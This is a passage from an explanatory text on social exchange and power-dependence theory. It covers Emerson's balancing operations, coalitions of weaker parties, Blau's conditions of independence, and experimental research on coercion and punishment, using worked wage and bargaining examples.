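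The number of deals a person could make also affected their share. In a grid where everyone had four partners, people who could make only one deal took 57% when they traded with people who could make three. Someone who wants three deals has to attract more partners and loses more from each refusal. Skvoretz and Willer had found the same pattern in small networks, where a person with several partners who had no one else to trade with took less from each deal when allowed to make more deals.

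In an earlier session with no limit on deals, people could trade with one partner without forgoing another. They had different numbers of partners, but 82% of the splits were even. This is good evidence that the advantage comes from negative connections and not from having many links.

### How common strong power is

Nearly all the theories predict that the person in the middle of a three-person line can take almost everything, and experiments confirm this. But Van Assen (2003), in *Exchange Networks: An Analysis of All Networks up to Size 9*, classified all 142,660 possible networks of up to nine people in which each person can make one deal, and found that only 4% were strong-power networks like this one. Of the 51 networks that researchers had studied, 43% were strong-power.

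Van Assen classified the networks with simple versions of power-dependence and exchange-resistance theory. The two disagreed about only 301 of them, or 0.2%. They therefore almost always agree on the kind of advantage a network offers, even though they give quite different shares for the four-person line.

The census implies that extreme advantages are rarer than the experimental literature might suggest, and that an analyst will usually be studying a weak-power or equal-power network, where exact predictions are least reliable. But the census counts each possible network shape once, however often it occurs among real firms or workers. *The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks* (2010) identifies two features that make strong power more likely: people with only one possible partner, and the absence of triangles. Markets that divide people into buyers and sellers have no triangles,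 because two sellers of the same thing do not trade with each other. Strong power could therefore be well above 4% in a labour market, especially where many workers have only one possible employer.

### Why people use less power than they have

Thye, Lovaglia and Markovsky, in *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks*, found that people conceded significantly more after missing a deal than they raised their demands after making one. So people in strong positions gain mainly because those in weaker positions bid against one another. This may be why the advantage stays small in the four-person line, where the people at the ends usually find a deal and rarely have to bid.

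Strong parties also hold back from using their power for social reasons, such as the concern for equity and commitment to a partner that Cook and Emerson observed. Edward Lawler and Jeongkoo Yoon later studied how such commitment develops. When two people repeatedly trade with success, they come to feel good about the relation and find each other predictable. They then tend to stay together even when one of them has a better alternative, and sometimes give each other small gifts. Equal partners trade more often, so they form these bonds more readily. A strong party that can choose among many competing partners may never become attached enough to hold back.

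Information can affect whether people reach a deal. In their earlier session, Chakraborty and colleagues sometimes charged players a private cost for each deal. They then compared cost-free games in which everyone knew there were no costs with cost-free games in which players could not be sure. Players closed 72% to 85% of possible deals when they knew there were no costs, and 93% to 97% when they were unsure. The terms of the deals showed no consistent difference. One explanation for the gap in agreement is that people refuse a small share more readily when they are certain that the other side is keeping the rest.

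Social status can also affect the terms people get, which a calculation from the network alone would miss. Shane Thye led people to believe that their partner had higher, equal or lower status than they did. High-status people got better terms, and the effect was large enough that status might make up for a weak position in the network.

### Bargains and favours

Almost all the tests so far used negotiated exchange, in which two people agree on terms that bind them both. Much of social life instead involves reciprocal exchange, in which one person does another a favour without knowing whether or when it will be returned. For example, a colleague covers someone's shift, or a neighbour lends a ladder. Early exchange theorists mainly studied reciprocal exchange and left out bargaining, while most later ones studied only negotiated exchange.

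*Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* (Molm, Peterson and Takahashi, 1999) reports a laboratory test of the prediction that people would use power less in reciprocal exchange than in negotiated exchange. On average, participants did use it less. The results supported the general argument but only some of the specific predictions about how the availability of alternatives would affect the use of power.

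The form of exchange changes what a strong party can do with its alternatives. An employer with two applicants can tell one what the other will accept and get a written agreement to a lower wage. A popular colleague with two friends who might cover a shift cannot set terms this way. The colleague can only do fewer favours in return, and risks losing a neglected friend's help. In the experiment, strong people gained more from their more dependent partners when they negotiated, but more from their less dependent partners when they exchanged favours. When bargaining, they seem to have preferred the safer course of continuing to deal with whoever needed them most.

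Earlier experiments by Molm and her co-workers also found that people thought a partner less trustworthy and less helpful after negotiating than after exchanging favours, even when they ended up with the same amount. *Conflict and Fairness in Social Exchange* (2006) attributes this to how visible the conflict is. In a negotiated deal, both people see at once that one person's gain is the other's loss, whereas favours pass in one direction at a time and the inequality builds up across many of them.

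The same network of alternatives can lead to different terms depending on how people exchange. A figure from a bargaining experiment is a reasonable starting point for wages or supply contracts, but it would probably overstate the inequality among friends or colleagues who help one another, even if the analyst has estimated their dependence correctly.

### Outside the laboratory

Willer and Emanuelson answered doubts about laboratory evidence by arguing that experiments test a theory, and that the theory is what one applies elsewhere. This answer works if the theory includes everything that matters outside the laboratory. Bonacich objected that the results of social experiments depend on culture, which would make tests of exact predictions meaningless. Willer and Emanuelson replied that experiments on exchange and coercion in the United States and in Communist-era Poland had not shown different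 outcomes. This reply weakens the strongest version of the objection, although two countries are a narrow basis for a general claim.

A more direct test uses networks that people formed themselves. D'Exelle, Gutekunst and Riedl (2025), in *The Effect of Network Degree on Bargaining*, recorded who traded with whom in 24 Ugandan villages and had pairs of villagers bargain. They varied whether each person knew who the other was, and so could take the other's trading position into account.

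The experiment partly supported the theory. When only one person knew the other's identity, demands changed in the expected direction. According to an earlier summary of the study, on a research page titled *Work in progress*, informed people asked for more if they had many trading partners and for less if their opponent did. The effect disappeared when both people knew each other's identity. Perhaps neighbours who recognise each other think about their wider relationship or what others will say, but the experiment does not establish why the effect disappeared.

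In the 2025 version, the number of trading partners affected both earnings and the chance of an agreement, regardless of what the two people knew. The earlier summary reported an effect on agreement but none on earnings, so the earnings result warrants more caution. The study measured position only by counting partners, so it is a better test of whether village trade connections affect bargaining at all than of equi-dependence or any other formula.

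*Price Information, Inter-Village Networks, and 'Bargaining Spillovers'* (Nyarko, 2022) reports a randomized experiment in Ghana that gave some small farmers information about crop prices. In the first year, these farmers received 9% more for their yams, a crop whose price people often bargain over, but no more for other crops. The information created no new buyers, so knowing what their yams were worth elsewhere was apparently enough to get the farmers better terms. Prices might have risen for other reasons, but the lack of any effect on other crops fits the idea that better information about outside options helps mainly where people bargain.

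Participants in an experiment divide a fixed number of points, so a strong party that demands more doesn't reduce the total. Outside the laboratory, such demands may reduce it, as Gulati and Sytch's results for car makers suggest, so even a correct estimate of who has the advantage may not predict who ends up better off.

### What an analyst can rely on

The measure is most reliable for predicting the direction of change. If a worker's best alternative improves while the employer's stays the same, the terms should move in the worker's favour, even if the improvement comes from a change several steps away in the network. The measure is fairly reliable for rank, such as which of two workers has the weaker position or which of two markets gives employers the greater advantage, but it makes mistakes, particularly when the predicted differences are small. For example, equi-dependence ranks the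 favoured position in the six-person line above the one in the four-person line, but the observed averages were in the reverse order.

Predictions of exact shares are much less reliable. In all five networks in the first table, favoured people gained less than equi-dependence predicted, and in four they gained less than half the predicted amount. An analyst who calculates that a merger of two employers will cost workers $400 a month should treat that figure as closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The full loss is most plausible when some workers are certain to be left without a job, the parties bargain openly over pay, and nobody expects to deal with the same partner for long.

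## How the weaker side can reduce an imbalance

The figures that measure an imbalance also show what would reduce it. Let V_A and V_B be the values that A and B place on their relation, and O_A and O_B their outside options. Each party's dependence is its value minus its outside option, so A's power advantage over B is

(V_B − O_B) − (V_A − O_A)

This number falls if V_B falls, O_B rises, V_A rises or O_A falls. Emerson derived the same four changes, which he called balancing operations, from his two determinants of dependence, value and availability, each of which can change for either party. B can come to want less of what A provides (withdrawal) or find it elsewhere (extending the network). A can come to value the relation more, usually because B gives A status, or lose its alternatives, usually because the people who might have replaced B join B in a coalition.

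The next table applies one operation at a time to the machine operator and the furniture maker. At her current wage, the operator would lose $800 a month if her employment ended, and the firm would lose $200.

| Change | Operator's loss | Firm's loss | Firm's advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| She stops caring about flexible hours and a short commute | 500 | 200 | 300 | 700 |
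| Another employer improves its offer by $600 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 400 |
| The firm comes to value her own work by $600 more | 800 | 800 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Possible replacements all insist on $600 more | 800 | 800 | 0 | 1,600 |

The last three changes all remove the firm's advantage, but they lead to different relations. A better offer elsewhere makes it easy for either side to leave. If the firm values her more or cannot replace her cheaply, both sides have more to lose from parting, so a strike or a dismissal would hurt both. Someone who wants to leave a stronger party has reason to look for other sources, while someone who wants to stay on better terms may do more by making that party need her.

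### Wanting less and minding less

B can withdraw without anyone else's cooperation, but B has to give up something B used to want. In Emerson's example of the three children, B responds to A's demands by losing interest in playing with others. Emerson expected withdrawal when circumstances blocked the other three operations.

Withdrawal also works only on things that the alternative doesn't provide. In the table, the operator's dependence falls by $300 because her best alternative job offers neither flexible hours nor a short commute. If both jobs offered these benefits, caring less about them would lower the value of both jobs and leave the gap in value unchanged.

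Emerson distinguished withdrawal from cost reduction, in which the weaker party learns to mind the stronger party's demands less. In his example, a young woman with strict morals badly wants to date, and a man takes her out occasionally while seeing others. When he makes sexual advances, she can give up on dating and perhaps plan a career, which reduces his power over her. She can also revise her moral views so that the advances trouble her less. This second response relieves the strain but leaves her as dependent on him as before and unprotected against his next demand.

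Cost reduction can even make the next demand easier to impose. Suppose the furniture maker tells the operator to work Saturdays, which she dislikes as much as losing $500 a month. She agrees because she would lose $800 by leaving. Once she works Saturdays, she would lose only $300 by leaving, so the firm cannot demand much more of her. But if she gets used to Saturdays and dislikes them only as much as losing $100, she would lose $700 by leaving, and the firm can demand a good deal more.

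Emerson suggested that cost reduction might explain why children adopt their parents' rules as their own and why members of low castes sometimes submit without apparent pain. He also expected it in balanced relations, where it deepens the tie. In the lecture slides *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, Jaquette calls cost reduction appeasement and rejects it as a strategy. A worker who has stopped complaining may be less dependent or only more resigned. To tell which, an analyst can ask whether she would now lose less by leaving.

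### Finding other sources

An alternative that one person finds can help others too. Suppose employer A has one job, worth 24 points, and workers B and C both need it. A can take nearly all the points. If B finds a second possible employer, X, who has no other applicant, the network becomes the line C–A–B–X. By equi-dependence, B's share of a deal rises from 0 to 16 and C's rises from 0 to 8, even though C has no new alternative. C gains because B no longer has to compete so hard for A's job. In experiments, people in C's position got more, about 10 points, when they traded.

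If C then finds another employer, Y, the result is the five-person line Y–C–A–B–X, in which the workers hold the two strong positions. Emerson noted that lengthening a network in this way balances some relations but not the network as a whole. However, the children in his example could play with several friends. When each person can make only one deal, the new links give B the advantage over A instead of just balancing their relation.

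B and C could also form a tie with each other. In Emerson's example, the two children who know only A become friends, so everyone has two playmates and the network is balanced. He proposed as a general rule that "power networks tend to achieve closure".

A closed network may not stay equal. Bonacich (1995), in *Four Kinds of Social Dilemmas within Exchange Networks*, considered a triangle in which only two of the three people can trade at a time. If everyone takes the best offer, each can expect to be included about two-thirds of the time. But if two of them agree to refuse all offers from the third, those two always trade with each other. The third then has no real alternative, even though all three still have two links.

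### Giving status

In the third operation, the weaker party gives the stronger one prestige, praise or money so that the stronger party values the relation more. This can look like a reward for being strong. Emerson thought prestige especially important because many people value it highly and it is easy to give.

Emerson illustrated the operation with a group of five members, where each relation is between one member and the group as a whole. The group depends most on A and least on E. He assumed that all five start with the same investment in the group, and that the members it values most could also join other groups easily. A therefore depends on the group least, and E depends on it most. In the table, the group's advantage is the member's dependence on the group minus the group's dependence on the member.

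| Member | Group's dependence on member | Member's dependence: at first | After giving status | After withdrawal | Group's advantage: at first | After giving status | After withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

At first the group is in danger of losing A and B, the members it most needs. The group gives them status they would not get elsewhere, so their dependence rises to 5 and 4 and the group gains power over them. D and E, who are still at a disadvantage, eventually lose some interest in the group, and their dependence falls to 2 and 1. Emerson expected this last stage only where few people join or leave. If newcomers keep arriving at the bottom, the group may remain at the middle stage, with its lowest members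 always striving for status.

The numbers are invented, but the middle stage leads to a testable prediction. Members' dependence at that stage runs 5, 4, 3, 4, 5 from top to bottom, so the group should have the most power over its highest and lowest members and the least over those in between. Emerson reported that, in groups with turnover, conformity was high at both extremes. He also reported that highly valued members conformed strongly only if other groups valued them too, which fits the idea that groups use status to keep people who could leave. He gave no figures for either finding.

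The members in this table end up in balance with the group but unequal to one another. At the start, a member's dependence on the group and the group's dependence on that member add up to 6 for everyone. At the end, they add up to 10 for A and 2 for E. The group has no advantage over either of them, but A has a close tie to the group and high status in it, while E hardly belongs to it.

Making oneself more valuable helps only if others do not become equally valuable. Jaquette illustrates the third operation with a worker who learns skills that the boss needs and other workers lack, and recalls being expendable as a research assistant before learning statistical programming. The example combines two of Emerson's variables. The skill makes the worker more useful to the boss, but it makes the boss more dependent on the worker only because a replacement would lack it. If every applicant learned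 to program, the boss's outside option would improve equally, and the worker would be as easy to replace as before.

### Friends who compete and friends who bargain as one

B and C can be close friends and still depend on A just as much. If they eat lunch together but each still accepts whatever A offers, A can still play them against each other. Their friendship reduces their dependence only if they can give each other what A gives them. Children who want playmates can do this, but two workers usually can't employ each other.

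If B and C refuse to deal with A separately, they form a coalition and become a single party, and A depends more on them. When B and C instead become each other's alternative to A, there are still three parties, and B and C depend less on A. Emerson insisted on this distinction, though he admitted that the difference in behaviour might be very small. The average points per round in each case, for one 24-point deal, are as follows.

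| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C compete for A's deal | nearly 24 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| B and C could also make a 24-point deal with each other | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B and C bargain with A as one | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The second row assumes that all three are left out equally often. In the third row, neither A nor the coalition has anyone else to deal with, so equi-dependence gives each side 12. B and C would do better with the extra link than with the coalition, but often only a coalition is available to workers.

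The coalition still has to share its 12 points. Emerson wrote that a coalition can resolve the imbalance if its members can enjoy A's rewards jointly. Wages are easy to divide, but if A has only one job, B and C must take turns or the one who works must pay the other. The most familiar coalition of this kind is a trade union, and Emerson read Marx's call to the workers of the world as a request for this operation. (He also traced group norms and authority to it.)

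### Undercutting, divide-and-rule and free riding

If B and C agree to accept no less than 12 points, and each expects to get the job half the time, each averages 6 points a round. Bonacich used invented payoffs to work out what happens if one of them breaks the agreement. The payoffs are converted here to the 24-point scale, with B's average first in each pair.

| | C holds out for 12 | C accepts less |
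|---|---|---|
| B holds out for 12 | 6, 6 | 0, 9.6 |
| B accepts less | 9.6, 0 | 2.4, 2.4 |

If C holds out, B gets 9.6 by accepting less and 6 by holding out. If C accepts less, B gets 2.4 by doing the same and nothing by holding out. The same is true for C, so each of them does better in that round by accepting less, whatever the other does. But if both accept less, each gets 2.4, when they could have had 6 each by both holding out. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

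A can exploit the dilemma by making a generous offer to one worker, B, so such an offer may give the coalition's other members good reason to worry. If A offers B 9.6 points, A keeps 14.4, only 2.4 more than under the agreement. But if C responds by competing, each worker's average falls to 2.4 and A keeps 19.2. A would gain from giving B even 13 points once, more than the coalition asks for, if that ended the coalition for good.

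Repeated dealing gives B and C a reason to resist accepting less. B gains 3.6 points by accepting less once, but loses 3.6 in every later round in which the two compete. If there is always a better than even chance of another round, and they never restore a broken agreement, B does better by holding out. Whitmeyer's argument that two weak parties could take turns with a strong one rests on this kind of calculation. The reasoning fails when C can't tell what B has accepted, or when B expects to leave soon.

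Larger coalitions also face free riding, in which someone outside the coalition benefits from the terms it has won. Suppose an employer has three jobs, each worth 24 points, and five workers apply. A coalition demands 12 points per job and divides its income equally among its members. Anyone outside the coalition can get a job by accepting slightly less than 12 points.

| Coalition members | Each outsider gets | Each member gets |
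|---|---|---|
| 5 | no outsiders | 7.2 |
| 4 | about 12 | 6 |
| 3 | about 12 | 4 |
| 2 | soon almost 0 | soon almost 0 |

If the others stay, a member who leaves a five-member coalition can raise her income from 7.2 to about 12, and one who leaves a four-member coalition can raise hers from 6 to about 12. When three members remain, the employer still needs one of them. If another leaves, the employer can fill all three jobs without the coalition. The two remaining members then earn nothing, so they start to undercut the other workers, and everyone's pay falls.

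A coalition is therefore useless below a minimum size, and people have a reason to leave as long as it is above that size. If everyone counts on the others to keep it going, it may never form. But the table also shows that some people would stay once the coalition has shrunk to three, because each member knows that leaving would soon ruin her own pay along with everyone else's.

### What happened when experimenters allowed coalitions

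Ordinary exchange experiments cannot show how often weaker participants unite because, as Bonacich pointed out, participants can communicate only by making and accepting offers. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, Karen Cook and Mary Gillmore set up three-person networks in 1984 in which one person was stronger than the other two because the relations had different values. They let the weaker two form a coalition. The weaker pair often did so, and the coalition and the strong person then divided the profits almost equally.

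Coalitions were most frequent when the imbalance was severe and least frequent when power was balanced. This comparison is more informative than the number of coalitions alone, since people might join forces just because an experimenter suggests it or they like company. If those were the main reasons, coalitions should have been about as frequent in the balanced networks.

Cook and Gillmore also considered networks in which one strong person dealt with several weak ones. Coalitions that included all the weak people balanced power and tended to last. Coalitions that left some of them out tended to fall apart, and they did not balance power because the strong person could still deal with those left out.

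In 2001 Brent Simpson and Michael Macy added the possibility of free riding on a coalition's offer and obtained the same main results as Cook and Gillmore. They had also predicted that coalitions above the minimum size would be unstable, since some members could leave safely, but the results did not support this. Neuhofer and colleagues suggest that members may have expected others to defect in the next round, which would make it best to stay. In the example with five workers, someone who expects two others to leave should count herself among the last three, all of whom the coalition needs.

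Simpson and David Willer found in *The Structural Embeddedness of Collective Goods* (2005) that how much a coalition can gain depends on how the relations in a network are connected, and that in some networks it gains nothing. Neuhofer and colleagues report that Simpson and Willer used sanctions to remove the incentive to free ride. Coalitions then raised weak people's earnings substantially in negatively connected networks, but made no difference where the strong person could deal with everyone. This makes sense, because nobody there has to outbid a rival, so a coalition has no bidding to stop.

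In the negatively connected networks, the strong person ended up with less than half the points. Equi-dependence doesn't explain this reversal, because it gives an even split when a single deal is at stake and neither side has an alternative. A strong person facing a united group may do worse because they stand to lose several deals at once, like the film director who needed all three actors.

Casey Borch and Willer compared coalitions of the weak with coalitions of the strong in 2006. They argued that the strong face no dilemma, since what is best for each is already best for all of them. A coalition should therefore help the weak but not make the strong more powerful, and their experiments supported this. However, the experiments' rules kept the weak from using some tactics available to real unions. For example, the coalition could not refuse to deal with one strong person while dealing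 with the others, as a union does when it strikes against one company at a time.

Communication helps weaker players even without a formal coalition. *Coalitions and Group Decision Making* describes an experiment with groups of five master's students whose power varied over four sessions. Communication among the weak players, along with social pressure, reduced what the strongest players obtained. In related games, where one player must be part of every winning deal, that player earns more when the group is larger and when players cannot communicate.

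Henry Walker and Willer found in 2014 that people were more likely to vote for a coalition when they believed that others in weak positions supported it. The experimenters had made up this support, so the result shows the effect of believing that others will join, not of persuasion by others. Coalitions also formed more often in small networks than in large ones, so large groups of weak people, who may need a coalition most, may also have the hardest time forming one.

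In the usual design, the members of a coalition make a joint offer and split the proceeds equally. Outside the laboratory, they first have to agree on how to share the gains, which creates another power relation. Emerson reported that the largest rewards within a coalition went to its least dependent member. A worker who could easily find another job may demand more than an equal share for joining a strike, and the others may have to agree. The experiments therefore show that people will use a coalition when they are given rules for acting together and dividing the proceeds, but they reveal less about whether people can establish those rules themselves.

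Research on coalitions has mostly concerned weak people who share a partner. According to a project abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, Emerson's model had the same limit. The abstract predicts coalitions even between people in quite distant parts of a network. It also suggests that trading partners in an unstable network may unite to reduce their uncertainty rather than because they are weak, as two partners in Bonacich's triangle do when they agree to ignore the third.

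### Group identity

People who see themselves as members of one group may care about what the others get, and this can change the dilemma that B and C face. Suppose B values each point C earns at a fraction w of a point of her own. If C holds out, holding out is worth 6 + 6w to B and accepting less is worth 9.6, so holding out is better if w is above 0.6. If C accepts less, holding out is worth 9.6w and accepting less is worth 2.4 + 2.4w, so holding out is better if w is above one-third. B should therefore hold out whatever C does if she values C's points at more than 0.6 of her own.

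Simpson and Macy (2004) studied the effect of social identity on coalitions. Evidence from outside exchange networks suggests that such an effect is likely. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 estimates of what leads people to take part in collective action. Identification with the group, a sense of injustice and a belief that action would work each had a medium-sized effect. The belief that action would work matters for coalitions because even a loyal worker may see no point in joining one that is below its minimum size.

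An identity that includes the stronger party might have a different effect. An employer that encourages everyone to feel part of one company may weaken the workers' sense of being a separate group, but it may also come to feel some obligation to them. Neuhofer and colleagues describe experiments in which more closely connected networks made people in strong positions, but not those in weak positions, more willing to share with the whole group. An appeal to common identity could work as a version of the third operation if the stronger party takes it seriously.

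### Do unbalanced relations tend toward balance?

Emerson thought that an unbalanced relation is unstable because it encourages the stronger party to use its power. The resulting demands create tension, which leads to cost reduction or to one of the balancing operations. He expected relations to tend toward balance but didn't claim that all of them reach it.

The argument has a gap because cost reduction relieves the tension without changing the imbalance. If the operator gets used to working Saturdays, she has less reason to look for another job or join a union. Emerson expected this process to upset an unbalanced relation, but it can help preserve it.

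In 1998, Edward Lawler and Jeongkoo Yoon found some evidence that weaker partners look for alternatives. Near the end of an experiment, they let participants deal with anyone in the network instead of only their original partners. People in balanced relations kept seeking each other out, and those with an advantage went back to their weaker partners, but the weaker partners tried to make deals with people who had not exploited them. Resentment and low earnings were apparently enough to prompt this, so the weaker partners did not need to understand the network.

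Like the coalition experiments, this one shows that people in the weaker position will use a way to reduce the imbalance when they have one, but it doesn't show that they usually have one. In the unbalanced networks studied in 1978, where the experimenters fixed everyone's alternatives, the gap in earnings persisted.

Stronger parties also have reasons to keep weaker ones from reducing their dependence. Robert Leik argued in 1992 that, if people try to maximize their power, those with an advantage will try to cut the links among their partners, while those at a disadvantage will try to create new ones. Each side needs enough information and skill to see which links matter, and a large employer will often have more of both than its workers. Jaquette gives the example of Black workers on an orange plantation under the Jim Crow laws of the American South, which made it hard for them to own a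 farm or take other jobs. Such laws worked directly against the second operation and kept wages low.

A weaker firm can escape its dependence on a stronger one by merging with it, but Casciaro and Piskorski found that unequal power made mergers less likely. The weaker party may want balance most when the stronger party is best able to refuse it.

A defender of Emerson can reply that he listed the possible changes without predicting which would occur. He wrote that any such prediction must rest on an analysis of the particular case. This answers the charge that he ignored obstacles, but it weakens his claim that unbalanced relations tend toward balance. No outcome would then count against the theory, because an imbalance that disappeared could be credited to a balancing operation, and even one that lasted fifty years could be explained by circumstances that blocked all four balancing operations.

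To test the claim, a researcher would have to establish beforehand which operations are available. She could record whether workers in different towns can reach other employers, organise without losing their jobs, or manage for a while without pay, and then see whether imbalances shrink faster where they can. Emerson's remark about withdrawal can also be tested. If people withdraw when the other three operations are blocked, workers with no other employer, no union and nothing that would make the firm value them more should gradually want the job less. But withdrawal seems least likely when the stronger party controls food, housing or medical care, since people can't easily stop wanting these.

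Some of the disagreement arises because "balance" has two meanings. Emerson's balancing operations change what people want or where they can get it. Cook and Yamagishi's equi-dependence concerns the terms of a deal, and it can be reached while the parties' alternatives remain just as unequal. In the three-person line, this happens when the middle person takes all 24 points. Evidence that bargainers move toward equi-dependence is therefore not evidence that the power imbalance is shrinking.

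### Blau's conditions of independence

Peter Blau paid more attention to how the stronger party keeps its advantage. In *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, he described four ways to avoid complying with someone who controls a needed service and, for each, what that person needs to keep power. These four conditions of independence resemble Emerson's operations, with one important exception.

| What keeps the weaker party independent | Nearest operation in Emerson | What the stronger party needs |
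|---|---|---|
| Having something to offer in return | Raising the value of the relation to the stronger party | Indifference to what the weaker party offers |
| Being able to get the service elsewhere | Finding other sources | A monopoly |
| Being able to take it by force | None | Law and order |
| Having ideals that make it possible to do without | Withdrawal | Values that keep people wanting the service |

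Emerson's list does not include force, because taking something from A changes neither how much B wants it nor where else B could get it. Blau's list includes force but has no separate entry for a coalition that refuses to deal, although people often have to unite before they can use force.

The last column is the more useful addition for judging whether an imbalance will last. Each balancing operation has an opposite that helps the stronger party. An employer can train several people for every job, buy the only rival in town, or offer loans that make workers need a steady wage. In the equation at the start of this section, these steps respectively raise O_A, lower O_B and raise V_B. An analyst who lists only the weaker side's options will tend to overestimate how much the imbalance will shrink, especially where the stronger side has more money and time to pursue its own options.

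The options are also not equally open to all weaker parties. Jaquette says Emerson's theory gives good guidance on when to refuse a boss's demands, but warns students that advice based on it went wrong when given to people who were not white men. Two workers with the same job and the same offers on paper may face different risks if they refuse a demand, so an estimate of what either could gain has to include the chance that the attempt will fail and the harm failure would do.

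## What dependence does not capture: force and legitimacy

A robber points a gun at a stranger and demands her wallet, and she hands it over. The robber has overcome her resistance, so by Emerson's definition he has power over her. Yet she wanted nothing from him before they met, and she would lose nothing if he disappeared. If that loss measures her dependence on him, her dependence is zero, and the equation P_AB = D_BA seems to fail.

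### Does the victim depend on the robber?

A defender of the equation can reply that the woman now depends on the robber for her safety. She values her life highly and only he can spare it, so her dependence is very high. Emerson probably would have agreed. French and Raven had listed several bases of power, including the ability to punish, and Emerson wrote in a footnote that dependence covers most if not all of them.

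Baldwin showed that it is easy to describe a robbery as an exchange in which the victim gives up her money and the robber lets her keep her life. He compared the robber to a physician who tells a patient that he will die within a year unless he can afford an expensive operation. The patient must also choose between his money and his life, but few people would object to calling his payment an exchange.

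Still, the patient would be worse off without the physician, whereas the victim would be better off without the robber. Whether she gains from the "exchange" depends on the baseline. Once the gun is out, she keeps her life for $200, but compared with an ordinary walk home she is $200 poorer. Baldwin suggested that the baseline can shift over time. A mugging is over too quickly for the victim to get used to the danger, but people held by hijackers or in concentration camps may come to expect death, and some have thanked their captors for sparing them.

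Asking whether the victim acted against her will doesn't help, because what people are willing to do depends on what others offer or threaten. Baldwin pointed out that most professors would refuse to work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour but would do it for a million. In the same sense, the victim is willing to hand over her wallet when threatened.

The equation can still make predictions under this reply. If the victim would pay up to $50,000 to avoid being shot, and believes that the robber will shoot if she refuses, she should give in to any demand below that amount. She should give in less readily if the gun looks fake or a police officer is nearby. These predictions could turn out to be wrong, but not if the analyst infers her dependence from her compliance. According to Baldwin, Blau rejected a concept of exchange broad enough to include all power partly because he feared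 a similar problem, that his theory would become tautological.

But the broader meaning of dependence undermines other parts of the theory. Emerson expected high dependence to make a relation cohesive, because people who would lose a lot by leaving have reason to stay. In the broad sense, a hostage depends on her captor for her life, but she will escape as soon as she safely can.

Some influence does not fit even the broad meaning. In another of Baldwin's examples, A secretly controls the temperature in B's room and turns up the heat until B takes off a sweater. A has made no demand and B has not resisted, so Emerson's definition of power has nothing to measure.

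### Opportunity costs and retaliation costs

Edward Lawler and Samuel Bacharach treated dependence and the capacity to punish as separate forms of power. Lawler explains that dependence involves only the opportunity cost of leaving, while punishment involves retaliation costs, which go beyond the withdrawal of benefits.

The machine operator would lose $800 a month if the furniture maker dismissed her. Suppose the firm could also give her a bad reference that would cost her another $300 a month. Refusing a demand could then cost her $1,100 a month. An analyst could lower her outside option by $300 and report a dependence of $1,100 a month, which would correctly predict what she would put up with. But this total would obscure that the two losses have different remedies. A law against malicious references would remove only the $300 loss.

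Dependence also limits how much a stronger party can punish someone who is free to leave. As with the Saturday shifts, each hardship the firm imposes on the operator reduces what she would lose by leaving, and she will leave if the hardships total more than $800 a month. Lawler quotes Emerson's 1972 remark that "to use power is to lose it". The remark does not apply when leaving does not stop the punishment, as when an owner can hunt down an escaped slave.

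In Lawler and Bacharach's experiments, participants bargained on behalf of imaginary groups, and in some versions they could destroy part of the other side's resources in each round. The experimenters varied the maximum share a participant could destroy, for example 10% or 90%. In two studies, participants did damage less often when both sides could do a lot of damage. In one of them, this difference appeared mainly in the later stages, after participants had experienced the consequences.

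When one side could do more damage than the other, both sides did damage more often than when they were equal, and the weaker side did so about as often as the stronger. Lawler's explanation is that the stronger side has less retaliation to fear, while the weaker side expects an attack and wants to show it will resist. He limited this explanation to weaker parties with a significant capacity to do harm, and suggested it may apply mainly where people do not accept the inequality as legitimate.

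Other research gives less support to deterrence. In a game about rival trucking companies, Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss found that people who had a way to harm each other used it, which led to retaliation. Results may conflict partly because opponents differ in how much they must give up to become more dangerous. In *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior*, Benard argues that aggression deters opponents who would have to give up a lot to increase their capacity for harm, but not those who would have to give up little. Benard tested this in two experiments.

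The ability to punish can also change the effect of dependence. In Lawler and Bacharach's early experiments, pairs reached agreement more often when they depended on each other equally. When later experiments added punishment, equal dependence had this effect only if the two sides could also punish each other equally and their mutual dependence was high. A measure of dependence alone would not have shown whether the two sides could punish each other equally.

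### Why people seldom punish

Exchange theorists had generally excluded punishment from their theories. In *Punishment and coercion*, Molm (2010) considers this restriction unnecessary and describes a ten-year project that began by comparing equivalent powers to reward and to punish. The exchanges were reciprocal, so participants rewarded or punished each other without negotiating.

Molm found that people in every position rarely used coercion, even those who got little from exchange and could have used punishment to get more. This was one of her most consistent findings, and it surprised her.

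In *Dependence and risk*, Molm (1997) attributes part of the difference to how people come to use each kind of power. As in Cook and Emerson's experiment, people can use reward power without intending to, just by turning to a better partner. But to use punishment effectively, a person has to notice that a partner has failed to give a reward, decide to punish the failure and do so consistently enough for the partner to see the connection. In the experiments, people usually punished less and less over time, before punishment could change their partner's behaviour.

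Fear of loss also discouraged people from punishing. Suppose a partner gives someone 8 points a round, and she thinks punishment might raise this to 10 but might also cut it to 0. She stands to gain 2 points or lose 8, so punishment is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of working. If a loss feels twice as bad as an equal gain feels good, the chance has to exceed about 89%. The more she depends on the partner's rewards, the more she risks by punishing. *The effects of coercion* (Molm, 1997) adds that norms of fairness also held people back.

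Molm found that reward power and coercive power had equal effects when people had only one of them. When people had both, they used coercion more, and it worked better, if the experimenters removed the risk of retaliation. This is evidence against the view that coercion always works less well the more people use it. But because the partners could not retaliate, the result does not establish that more frequent punishment would work where retaliation is possible.

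These findings apply best to people with a continuing relationship to protect. In *A theory of coercion in social exchange* (2010), Molm limits her theory to relations in which each party can both reward and punish the other, and neither can change the network or avoid the other's actions. Colleagues on a small team come close to meeting these conditions, but a robber and his victim do not, since the robber has no future rewards to lose and may never see the victim again.

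### Coercion as a separate structure

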